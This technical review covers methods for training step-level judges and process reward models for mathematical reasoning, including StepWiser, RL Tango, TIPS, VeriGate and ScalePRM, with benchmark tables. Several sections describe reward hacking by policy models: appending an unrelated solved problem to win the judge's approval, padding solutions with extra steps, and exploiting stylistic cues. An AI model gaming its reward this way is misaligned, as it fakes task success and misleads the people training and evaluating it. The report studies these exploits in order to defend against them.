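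| Success before → after | Absolute | Ratio | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 10% | good | bad (0.17) | bad (−0.40) |
| 60% → 40% | good | bad (0.67) | good (0.32) |
| 60% → 55% | good | good (0.92) | good (0.54) |

The relative rules assign the error to the chunk where the success rate drops. If success falls from 60% to 10% and then stays at 10%, the ratio rule passes the later chunk even if it builds on the mistake. That suits ProcessBench, which only requires finding the first error. The estimates are noisy, though. Even if a chunk leaves the true chance of success at 60%, the ratio rule will label it bad about one time in eight because of random differences between two independent sets of 16 completions. Labelling the chunks for the larger model also took about 14 days on eight A100 processors.

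### Training the judge to reason

For each chunk, the judge receives the problem, the solution so far and the new chunk. It writes an analysis and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". Training uses GRPO, which compares four judgments of the same chunk. Each judgment gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The four judgments soon tended to agree, which made every advantage zero and stalled training after about 200 steps. The team raised the upper clipping limit to keep the judgments varied, and discarded surplus examples until good and bad labels were equally common.

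On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter judge did far better than discriminative judges that the team fine-tuned on the same labels:

| Labelling rule | Discriminative judge | StepWiser |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Effective reward | 39.7 | 61.9 |

Voting over eight judgments per chunk raised the best score to 64.1. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored 36.1 with absolute labels, 36.2 with ratio labels and 34.8 with effective-reward labels, which contradicts Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that relative labels are consistently better.

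The team then removed parts of the method, using ratio labels throughout. Without written reasoning, the larger judge fell from 60.5 to 47.9. Without balanced labels, it fell to the same 47.9. Averaging its accuracies across the four parts of ProcessBench shows where the losses came from:

| 7-billion-parameter judge | First error found | Correct solutions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58.9% | 62.8% |
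| No written reasoning | 39.8% | 61.8% |
| Labels not balanced | 35.8% | 72.8% |

Removing either the written reasoning or the label balancing made the judge miss many more errors. Xiong and colleagues describe the drop without written reasoning as a general decline, but accuracy on correct solutions hardly changed. Without balancing, the judge approved steps too often, even though only 56.5% of the ratio labels in the smaller model's data were good. If used as a reward, either weakened judge would reward more flawed solutions.

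Written reasoning helped the smaller judge much less, adding only 1.9 points, probably because a weak model has less reasoning ability to draw on. Online training mattered more. The smaller judge scored 36.2 with reinforcement learning, but 23.1 when the team instead fine-tuned it once on a fixed set of selected judgments.

### Using StepWiser to choose training data

The team also used the judge to improve the policy. For each problem, they sampled several solutions, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned the policy on the one with the best average chunk score. Average accuracy on two mathematics tests rose from 60.1% to 63.0%. Selecting by the answer alone gave 60.9%, and selecting with the best discriminative judge gave 61.9%.

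The judge sorted a fixed pool of solutions after an answer check had removed the wrong ones. It was not used as the reward in online reinforcement learning. The 2.1-point improvement over answer-only selection is evidence that the judge can tell which correct solutions are better, but not that it would remain reliable if a policy were trained to maximize its scores.

Another experiment used no known answers once the judge was trained. The policy wrote one chunk at a time, and whenever the judge rejected a chunk, the policy discarded it and tried again, up to five times. Accuracy on the same two tests rose from 57.4% to 63.3%, with no change to the policy's weights.

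### RL Tango: training the judge alongside the policy

StepWiser's judge learns from a fixed set of labels, so it can fall behind if a policy keeps changing. *RL Tango* (2025) describes a system that trains the policy and judge together and needs no step labels. Its judge checks each step in writing, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The judge earns a reward of 1 when its verdict agrees with the check against the known answer, plus a smaller reward for following the format, but no direct reward for its judgments of individual steps.

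The policy learns from both the answer check and the judge's step judgments. If a solution has $K$ steps, each step earns $+1/K$ if the judge approves it and $-1/K$ if not. GRPO turns the two kinds of reward into separate advantages and combines them:

$$A = (1-\alpha)A_{\text{answer}} + \alpha A_{\text{steps}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays toward 0.001, so the judge has its greatest influence early on, but the answer check dominates throughout. The judge updates once for every three policy updates.

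After 200 policy updates, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% when the same training used only the answer check. The gain is large for a signal with so little weight, but part of it comes from very small tests. The rise from 10% to 20% on AIME 2025, for example, is three more problems out of 30. Accuracy also rose by 6.8 points on MATH-500 and 7.0 on OlympiadBench, which are much larger. The comparison doesn't account for the extra computation needed to run and train the judge.

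Two failures show how much the method depends on the judge's training. Early on, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, so the judge learned to reject everything. The team fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions. In another experiment, on joining the last letters of words, the team froze an inaccurate judge while the policy trained. The policy ended up less accurate than one trained without a judge, even though its training still included the answer check.

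Answer checking also limits how far the policy can exploit the step reward. When *ScalePRM* combined Tango's step reward with a judge's verdict instead of an answer check, the policy learned to exploit the step reward.

### TIPS: better step checking from outcome labels

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge without step labels, and it scored 85.2 on ProcessBench. Xiong and colleagues had taken StepWiser's 18-point lead over Tango's judge, which scored 43.9, as strong evidence for training on explicit step labels. The newer result makes it doubtful that the labels explain that lead.

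In TIPS, the judge reasons about a solution, labels every step, and then gives a verdict on whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on this verdict. GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the judge wrote, so training also reinforces careful checking if it leads to the right verdict more often. Training on just 3,200 labelled solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 and the Instruct version's from 63.8 to 77.7.

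Fan and colleagues give an information-theoretic reason to expect this:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side measures how much the judge's written reasoning $Z$ reveals about which steps are correct, $Y$, beyond what the model's initial reading of the solution, $R$, already contains. On the right, $D$ is whether the final answer is correct, $P_e$ is the judge's error rate in predicting $D$, and each $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose that, given the initial reading, the final answer is equally likely to be right or wrong (1 bit), the judge is wrong about $D$ 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing every step label would leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about $D$. The reasoning must then provide at least 0.33 bits of information about which steps are correct.

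This is a limited explanation. The bound can never exceed one bit, because the outcome is yes or no, while finding the first error in a ten-step solution can take about 3.5 bits. The bound also applies to information in the reasoning, not to the accuracy of the step labels that follow. TIPS probably works as well as it does because some models can already check steps, and the reward makes them do it more reliably.

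Fan and colleagues' experiments fit that view. When they had the Instruct model output labels without reasoning first, training raised its ProcessBench score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. With the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the outcome judgments improved quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version of that model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both. So the low Tango score may be due as much to the judge's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, as to the lack of step labels.

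The gains don't come from better problem-solving either, so checking is apparently a skill that developers can train on its own. The Thinking model's accuracy on a 2026 competition barely changed, from 80.0% to 80.8%. When the team used answer-checked rewards to train the Instruct model to solve problems, its ProcessBench score fell slightly, to 62.8.

It is less clear how useful the better judge would be as a reward, because Fan and colleagues didn't use it to train a policy. When they had judges choose among eight solutions to each problem, the untrained Thinking model chose correctly 72.8% of the time. TIPS raised this to only 73.3%, despite adding 25 points on ProcessBench. Choosing a solution probably depends more on the verdict than on the exact location of an error. Two experts also read the Instruct version's feedback on 60 solutions and found both the right location and an accurate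 explanation for only 38.

Outside mathematics, the correctness of individual steps is less closely tied to the outcome. An AI agent can fail because it left out an action, even if every step it took was correct. On agent tasks, TIPS raised the Thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%.

### VeriGate: step scores only when every answer is wrong

Known answers can also determine when step scores are used. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its rollouts fail the answer check, which happened on 45.6% of MATH training problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only in these cases. When some rollouts are right and others wrong, it updates the model using the answer check alone.

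VeriGate gets its scores from an existing discriminative PRM rather than a step judge, but the same rule could control a step judge. As in *DeepSeekMath*, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones, but VeriGate adds up the raw scores before normalizing the sums across all steps in the group.

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% and 12% for their two policies. These are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, mean accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.0 for the smaller policy and 1.6 for the larger one, and over two-thirds of the smaller policy's gain came from one benchmark. The comparisons with and without the answer check are more striking. These are the smaller policy's mean accuracies:

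| Reward | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Summed step scores, always | 21.7% |
| Summed step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

The same scores badly damaged the policy when used everywhere but helped it when the answer check controlled them. Changing how the scores combine mattered much less once that control was in place.

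Agrawal and colleagues also found signs of reward hacking when the policy trained on the product of step scores. Its solutions scored 0.51 with the PRM used in training but only 0.03 with another PRM, while VeriGate's scored 0.20 and 0.14. In both cases fewer than 2% of the answers were right. Wrong solutions that scored highly tended to be longer and to repeat certain stylistic words.

The team proves that VeriGate's advantages don't change if a policy raises all the summed rewards in a group by the same amount. But the proof doesn't cover a policy that raises every step's score by the same amount, because longer solutions have more steps to sum. If a style of writing adds 0.1 to each step's score, the first step of a ten-step solution gains 1.0 in its sum, while the first step of a five-step solution gains 0.5. The policy therefore still has an incentive to add steps. The step scores are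 active only when every rollout in a group is wrong, so the answer check can't correct a bad choice within that group.

*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen et al., 2026) also uses a step judge to distinguish among the solutions in a group when all of them are wrong. The method helped most in the early and middle parts of training, when such groups are common, but not on every benchmark.

### What has to replace the answer key

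Developers training a judge use known answers to find problems of useful difficulty, test whether a chunk made success less likely, and detect when good labels outnumber bad ones. Without known answers, they have to rely on another model's judgment for the labels. *ScalePRM* takes votes over repeated checks, while Gadetsky and colleagues use a model's token probabilities, in scores that can also be combined with answer checks. Either approach can teach the judge to miss the same errors as the labelling model. Going without known answers may do little harm if the judge starts from a model that already checks steps well, since TIPS needed only 3,200 yes-or-no labels. Known answers can also bias the labels. Rahman and colleagues found in *ScalePRM* that a labelling model shown the known answer tended to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when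 it was wrong.

The answer check is harder to replace while the policy is training. VeriGate uses it to keep the step scores from overruling a correct answer. Tango also uses it to train the judge on the policy's latest solutions, so the judge loses reward if it approves a new kind of wrong answer. A judge trained in advance isn't corrected this way, and you can't tell from its rewards whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge.

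The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that learned verification can add detail to an available target "without changing where the target ultimately originates". In StepWiser, Tango and TIPS, that target is still a known answer. A system without an answer key needs another source of correct judgments, and that source must stay accurate even on solutions the policy has learned to write to satisfy it.

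## How ScalePRM trains a step judge without known answers

ScalePRM replaces the answer key with repeated checking. A strong language model checks each solution up to 16 times without seeing the correct answer, a vote turns the checks into labels, and a smaller judge learns from the labels. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues at Amazon and UCLA introduced the method in *SPARK* (December 2025) and later renamed it ScalePRM.

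Majority votes made a poor reward because the policy's mistakes fed into the next vote. ScalePRM takes the vote once, on solutions from a model that isn't trained on the result, so wrong labels don't become more common as training goes on.

### Writing and checking the solutions

The team picked 8,000 mathematics problems at random from a public training set. The problems have known answers, but the pipeline does not use them. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in numbered steps, 64,000 in total. A larger and newer model, Qwen3-32B, then checked the solutions. This report calls it the *checker* to distinguish it from the judge, which is later trained on its output.

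The checker is prompted to grade each solution like a teacher. It analyses every step, labels it correct or incorrect with no partial credit, and ends with a yes or no on whether the answer is correct. One of the prompt's two worked examples concerns the sum a person must invest at 7% interest, compounded quarterly, to have $60,000 after five years. The student sets up the problem properly but calculates 1.0175 to the 20th power as 1.4191 instead of 1.4148. The worked check labels that step and the later ones incorrect, including the final rounding, which the student did properly but on a wrong number. StepWiser's ratio rule could pass a step like this rounding.

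The example also shows that a check can have the right label but an incomplete explanation. The student's next step divides 60,000 by 1.4191 and gets about 42,354, but the correct result is about 42,280. The worked check attributes the wrong result to the earlier miscalculation and doesn't mention this second mistake. Voting can't filter out such faults because it compares only labels.

### Combining the checks

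The simplest set of training data uses one check per solution. Rahman and colleagues compared it with four ways of spending more computation.

Voting on the verdict takes 16 checks, finds the more common final yes or no, and keeps one check at random from those that gave it. Voting on each step is stricter. If $v_i^{(j)}$ is the label that check $j$ gives step $i$, the consensus label for the step is

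$$v_i^* = \arg\max_{v \in \{\text{correct},\,\text{incorrect}\}} \sum_{j=1}^{16} \mathbb{1}\big[v_i^{(j)} = v\big],$$

which is just the label that most checks gave it. The method then keeps one check at random from those that match the consensus on every step.

Suppose a solution has four steps, the third contains an error, and the fourth builds on it. Three checks might come out like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Verdict |
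|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect | No |
| Check B | correct | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | No |
| Check C | correct | correct | correct | incorrect | No |
| Consensus | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect | |

A, B and C all reach the right verdict, so a vote on the verdict would be equally likely to keep any one of them, and two times out of three it would train the judge to flag the wrong step. Only A matches the step-by-step consensus, so the method adds A's labels and written reasons to the training data unchanged, without combining parts of different checks.

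Sometimes no check matches the consensus. If A had also wrongly rejected step 1, the consensus would be the same, but each of the three checks would differ from it on at least one step, so none could be selected. Such cases were presumably rare with 16 checks, because about 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions survived filtering.

In self-critique, the checker writes a single check and then criticizes it under a second prompt, looking for missed errors, false alarms, wrong explanations and a verdict that doesn't match the step labels. A third prompt merges the check and the criticism into one text that reads as if the checker had written it in one go and reconsidered along the way. The hybrid method first selects a check by voting on the verdict, then applies self-critique to that check.

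Self-critique takes three generations per solution, or about 190,000 in all. Either kind of voting takes about a million, and the hybrid takes slightly more.

### Three judges from the same checks

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to reproduce the selected checks, keeping different amounts of each one:

- The ORM learns only the final yes or no.
- The PRM learns to write a label for each step and then the verdict, without reasons.
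- PRM-CoT learns to write a rationale before each label, and then the verdict. (CoT stands for "chain of thought".)

All three write their output as text, and all three read the whole solution before they begin. None sees a known answer. The ORM can't take ProcessBench, which requires the location of the first error, so the comparison covers the other two:

| How the training labels were made | PRM | PRM-CoT |
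|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Self-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the verdict, then self-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Known answer shown to the checker | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step gave the best score for both judges. Self-critique helped when there was only one check, but after a vote it raised one judge's score by 0.3 points and lowered the other's by 1.3.

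The best PRM also beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model that scored 61.9 when prompted to find errors. The PRM's advantage came only from harder problems. It scored 65.7 to GPT-4o's 53.5 on the hardest of the four sets, but 72.0 to GPT-4o's 79.2 on grade-school problems.

Rationales lowered the ProcessBench score in every row, which is surprising because written reasoning helped a great deal in StepWiser and TIPS. The difference is probably due to the training method. Reinforcement learning rewarded those judges for reasoning that led to the right judgment, while ScalePRM's judges learn by imitation, and most of the text PRM-CoT imitates is the wording of the rationales. PRM-CoT was still the better judge for training a policy, which is the purpose of these judges.

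### Why labels made with the answer did worse

Judges trained on labels made without the known answer were better than those trained on labels made with it, possibly because a checker shown the answer judges the steps by the outcome instead of working through them. Its labels would then be least reliable when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step.

But there may not be much to explain, because the PRM's lead is only 1.1 points, about as large as the uncertainty in a test of 3,400 solutions. PRM-CoT also leads, by 2.5 points, so there may well be a small but real difference.

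The comparison may also be uneven, because the paper doesn't state how many checks went into each label made with the answer. If it was one, the table compares 16 checks without the answer to a single check with it. The like-for-like comparison would then be with the first row, where the answer helped by 2.5 points for the PRM and 3.4 for PRM-CoT. Seeing the answer may help the judge catch many errors that it would otherwise miss in a single check, while also introducing a bias. Voting over 16 checks made with the answer would separate the two effects. The result could go either way, since a vote removes random mistakes but leaves a bias in place.

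The experiment is evidence that more checking can make up for the lack of an answer key, at least on problems like these.

### How much of the gain is distillation

The checker has more than twice as many parameters as the judge and comes from a newer model family. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called *distillation*, and it usually helps even without voting. Before training, the judge (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) scored 52.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to find errors. Training on single checks raised this to 63.9, and voting on each step raised it to 67.5. About three-quarters of the 15.3-point gain therefore came from imitating the checker, and a quarter from voting.

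PRM-CoT gains 7.6 points from imitation and 5.9 from voting, a more even split. But voting only selects among the checker's own outputs, so these gains don't show how much voting would help if the checker were no stronger than the judge.

The paper's results don't include a comparison with the checker itself. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific and logical reasoning, also tested Qwen3-32B on ProcessBench. The model scored 65.9 when answering directly and 76.5 when allowed to think at length. If ScalePRM's checks came from the direct mode, the best judge scored slightly higher than the checker that labeled its training data. This is possible because random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out over 63,000 examples. If the checks came from the thinking mode, the best judge scored nine points lower than the checker, and a developer who could afford to run the checker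 would do better to use it directly.

### Known answers in the checker's training

ScalePRM uses no known answers in its labels or its judges' prompts, but its checker was trained with many. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team first collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, each with a verified reference answer or test cases. An earlier reasoning model wrote solutions, and the team discarded those with wrong final answers and trained on a selection of the rest. The team then used GRPO for reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems, each with a way to verify the answer. In a later stage covering more general tasks, part of the reward came from a model that compared responses with reference answers.

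The smaller Qwen3 models skipped most of this training and learned by imitating larger ones. The 32-billion-parameter model was one of those larger models, so its ability to reason about mathematics comes in large part from its own answer-checked training.

ScalePRM still needs no answers to label its 8,000 new problems, and the same pipeline could label problems that nobody has solved. But the checker had already learned from answer keys in the same field. The experiments don't show whether the method would work in a field without answer keys, where Rahman and colleagues hope to use it.

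*LSR-Ben* gives some reason to doubt Qwen3-32B as a checker. The model averaged 45.4 with thinking enabled across the benchmark's nine areas of science and logic, 31 points below its ProcessBench score. Some of that drop must come from harder material, since Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model tested, also fell, from 84.4 to 64.4. But Qwen3-32B fell further, and any judge trained on its checks would learn its mistakes.

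### Errors that the checks share

Voting works well on mistakes that vary from one check to the next. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of mislabeling a certain step, independently of the others. The majority of 16 checks will be wrong only about 5% of the time, counting half of the ties as wrong. But if a systematic error makes the checker mislabel the step 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 95% of the time. Voting also removes the disagreement between checks that might have warned someone of the error.

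A bigger checker may not solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a language model repeats each time it answers the same question. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but repeated errors stayed as common or became more common. Different models often repeated different errors, and adding evidence from a second model made these errors easier to detect.

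That suggests using several different checkers instead of 16 checks from one, but different models also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that errors across a panel of nine language models were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The best single model did better than the panel, because redundant votes from weaker models diluted its judgments. ScalePRM's 16 checks all come from the same weights, so they are unlikely to be more independent than the panel's votes.

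### Comparison with the judges of 2026

GPT-4o was already an old model when ScalePRM appeared, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their judges only with models that don't reason at length. Newer judges score much higher on ProcessBench:

| Judge | How it learned to check | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prompt only | 61.9 |
| ScalePRM's best PRM (14B) | checks combined by voting | 67.5 |
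| GPRM (14B) | a stronger model's analyses, human step labels | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | prompt only | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | prompt only | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | prompt only | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, thinking | prompt only | 84.4 |
| TIPS (4B) | whether final answers were right | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | prompt only | 87.9 |

The GPRM score comes from *GPRM* (2026), in which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues argue that a judge labelling a step should see the later steps and its own earlier judgments. ScalePRM's judges already see both, since they read the whole solution and write their labels in order, so the eight-point difference probably has more to do with training. GPRM was trained first on a strong model's analyses of solutions with inserted errors, and then on difficult examples from the human-labelled PRM800K.

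ScalePRM compares less favourably with TIPS. Fan and colleagues report that their small judge also beat GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, and it needed only 3,200 solutions labelled by final answer, whereas ScalePRM used a million unaided checks. TIPS started from a much newer model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels helped. Still, where answers exist, using them this way seems to need less data and work better.

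Where they don't exist, the prompted models' results in the table suggest that a current reasoning model could do the checking, which would be simpler than ScalePRM's approach. Training a small judge would then mainly save computation. The newest models may be better still. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 located 85% of first errors exactly and accepted 97% of correct solutions, on 200 of ProcessBench's easier items. However, the judge in that study was given reference solutions, so the result doesn't show how well the model does without them.

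High scores on ProcessBench also mean less than they once did. *OPV* (2025) reports that most models that reason at length can detect whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error with an F1 above 90, although locating the error is harder. The benchmark's solutions come from older models that didn't think before answering, and their mistakes tend to be elementary. On *Hard2Verify*, which uses recent models' solutions to difficult open-ended problems, a 72-billion-parameter PRM that scores 78.3 on ProcessBench scored only 37.3. ScalePRM's judges had an easier task in training than *Hard2Verify* sets, because the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens.

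## ScalePRM in training: results against answer checking, and three exploits

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues tested ScalePRM's judges in training by running GRPO with rewards from the judges and, for comparison, with rewards from an ordinary answer check. On six mathematics benchmarks, the policy trained with the best judge averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for the policy trained with the answer check. This is surprising because only the answer check had access to the correct answers. In other runs, the policy ended up solving almost no problems while receiving perfect scores from the judge.

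### The training set-up

The policy was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained heavily on mathematics but follows instructions poorly. It has to mark where each step begins and ends so that the judge can score the steps. The team therefore first fine-tuned it on 113,000 solutions from the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with each step enclosed in one kind of tag and the final answer in another.

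Reinforcement learning then used a separate set of 17,000 problems. GRPO sampled 16 rollouts per problem, each at most 2,048 tokens long, and applied a weak penalty for drift. All the problems have known answers, but only the comparison run used them. The judged runs did not use known answers to train the judge, prompt it or reward the policy.

### Four ways of turning judgments into rewards

The judge labels every step and ends with a verdict, and the team tried four ways of using the labels and verdict. Let $y_i$ be the verdict on rollout $i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), $c_{i,k}$ the label of its step $k$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), and $K_i$ its number of steps.

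The simplest reward is the verdict alone:

$$r_i = y_i.$$

The paper calls this reward "process-aware" because the judge goes through the steps before reaching a verdict. The policy receives only a single yes or no for the whole rollout.

The second reward blends the verdict with the share of steps that the judge marked correct:

$$r_i = 0.4 \cdot \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i} c_{i,k} + 0.6\, y_i.$$

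*Selective advantage* keeps the verdict as the reward but changes which tokens it affects. If $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage and $k(t)$ is the step that contains token $t$, then

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } c_{i,k(t)} = y_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the judge accepts a solution but marks one of its steps wrong, training doesn't reinforce that step. When the judge rejects a solution, training discourages the steps it marked wrong and neither reinforces nor discourages the rest.

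The last option, the *global step reward*, comes from *RL Tango*, with the judge's verdict in place of the answer check. Each step earns

$$r_{i,k} = \frac{c_{i,k}}{K_i},$$

where a wrong step now counts as −1 instead of 0. As in *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO normalizes these rewards across the group and adds them up from each token's own step onward. A weighted average combines this sum with the verdict's advantage.

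The team compared the four by their average score on three benchmarks, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, always using PRM-CoT, the judge that writes rationales. The blend did worst. The verdict alone reached 41.13%, and adding the global step reward raised this only to 41.19%, probably because the judge's verdict already depends on the step labels it has just written. Selective advantage reached 44.0%, but only after the team had dealt with an exploit.

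The 47.4% in the main comparison comes from training with only the judge's overall verdict as the reward. The judge checked every step, but the policy received one yes-or-no reward per solution, as in answer-checked training.

### Results on six benchmarks

The main results use greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks its most likely next token and gets one attempt at each problem. The team also drew 16 random samples per problem. These are the averages over the six benchmarks, in percent:

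| Training | One greedy attempt | Average of 16 samples | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5 | 34.6 | 50.0 |
| Answer check | 43.9 | 41.4 | 59.5 |
| Judge without rationales (PRM) | 44.1 | 40.3 | 57.9 |
| Judge with rationales (PRM-CoT) | 47.4 | 45.2 | 61.9 |

PRM-CoT does better than answer checking on all three measures. The judge without rationales ties with it on the greedy attempts and does worse on the other two measures.

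The training curves give different averages, which cover only MATH-500 and the two AIMEs. PRM-CoT reached 41.13%, answer checking 38%, the judge without rationales 34.0%, and the ORM, which judges only the final answer, 33.53%. Mixing these averages with the results behind the table above would be misleading, because on the same three benchmarks those results give PRM-CoT 45.1% with greedy decoding and 44.3% over 16 samples. PRM-CoT's lead over answer checking is similar in each case, at 3.1 points on the curves, 2.8 with greedy decoding and 4.0 over 16 samples. The claim that a judge without rationales matches answer checking is much weaker, since that judge was four points behind on the curves.

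ProcessBench had ranked the two step judges in the opposite order. The team attributes PRM-CoT's success in training to the richer feedback in its rationales. But the reward uses only the judge's yes-or-no verdict, so the policy never receives that feedback. The rationales can help only by making the verdicts more accurate on this policy's solutions or harder to manipulate, neither of which ProcessBench measures.

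The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, shown in the table's last column, rose on all six benchmarks, for example from 23% to 40% on AIME 2025. This suggests that the judge did more than reward what the policy already tended to write, because that kind of sharpening should rarely help with problems the policy almost never solves. Sharpening is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though it could explain part of it, on problems where the right answer was rare but still more common than any other answer.

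### The random-reward control

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is known to improve even under rewards that contain no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports an experiment in which random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

The ScalePRM team checked for this by giving each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin flip. Average accuracy on the three benchmarks stayed at its starting level of 29.67%.

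The coin flips probably failed here because of the fine-tuning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B far more than the instruction-tuned version. The base model's score starts artificially low because the test's format doesn't suit it, and almost any training can recover the difference. ScalePRM's policy had already learned its format from 113,000 solutions and scored 79% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning began. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found that the starting point matters. When two versions of a model were trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, one changed more than the other.

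The control shows that the updates alone would not have raised the score from this starting point. It matters less for the comparison with answer checking, because both policies began from the same fine-tuned model and had the same chance to recover any hidden ability.

### Appending a solved problem

In the runs described so far, a solution had to contain exactly one answer tag and exactly one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer. Without these format rules, using the verdict as the reward failed. With either step judge, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 and both AIMEs fell almost to zero. With the ORM, training looked healthy until about step 400 and then collapsed in the same way.

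The policy had learned to attempt the problem and then add a different one that it could solve. In one of the paper's examples, a woman walks nine kilometres at two different speeds, with a coffee stop of fixed length, and the question is how long the walk takes at a third speed. The policy sets up the equations and finds the right initial speed, 2.5 kilometres per hour, but fails to reach the answer of 204 minutes. It then multiplies a two-number matrix by −½ twice, which is unrelated to the problem. The matrix multiplication is correct, and the judge gave the whole response a reward of 1.0.

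The judge had evaluated the appended problem instead of the real one, perhaps because of its training data. The solutions in that data came from a model that was trying to solve the given problem, so probably few if any of them switched to a different one.

GRPO can spread such a trick quickly, even if it is rare at first. Suppose all 16 rollouts of a hard problem are wrong, and one of them happens to continue with an easy exercise and earns a 1. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242, so that rollout's advantage is

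$$\frac{1 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx 3.9,$$

while the other 15 get −0.26 each. No honest solution is there to compete with it. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment that fits this account, in which the damage from a flaw in the reward depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained by doing so. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did no such harm, because the policy gained too little from it.

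The same trick has appeared without a language-model judge. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced the self-certainty reward, describes a version in which a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence. Around the 100th update, the policy began appending an already-solved problem to its answers. Responses suddenly got longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the reward came from the current policy's own confidence, although that reward led to collapse in the ScalePRM team's run. Appending an easy solved problem seems to raise a solution's score under quite different rewards, as long as the scorer stays fixed and scores everything the policy writes.

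The format rules stopped the exploit in ScalePRM. An ordinary program can check them, so the policy can't get past them with convincing text. But they work because a mathematics problem has one short final answer, which can be boxed to mark the end of the solution. A proof or a research plan has no such marker. The rules also cover only the form of the exploit that the team had seen. A policy could still switch to an easier problem halfway through its solution and box a single answer, and only the judge could catch this.

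### Splitting the work into more steps

The blended reward failed even with the format rules in place. Its 40% for the share of correct steps pays out on rejected solutions too, and the policy can raise that share without fixing any mistake. A rejected solution with four of its five steps correct earns

$$0.4 \times \frac{4}{5} + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.32.$$

If the policy spreads the same four sound steps over 19 smaller ones and makes the same mistake, it earns

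$$0.4 \times \frac{19}{20} + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.38.$$

A difference of 0.06 can matter even though a favourable verdict is worth 0.6, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which is small when the judge rejects every rollout. If three rejected rollouts get 0.32 and a padded fourth gets 0.38, the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. The padded solution is then reinforced as strongly as the only correct solution in a group of four would be under answer checking.

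The paper shows the policy's solutions at two points in training to the same kind of problem, which asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy used 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at step 270. The later solution devotes separate steps to remarks such as "17 represents a number in base *b*", and takes nine steps to cover what the earlier one did in two. Most of this padding is at the beginning. The judge learned from checks that also marked steps wrong when they built on an earlier error, so extra steps are most reliably counted as correct if they come before any error can occur.

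Both versions reach the right answer, 70. Only the longer one mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the judge marked that step wrong, the reward would fall by one thirty-ninth of 0.4, or about 0.01.

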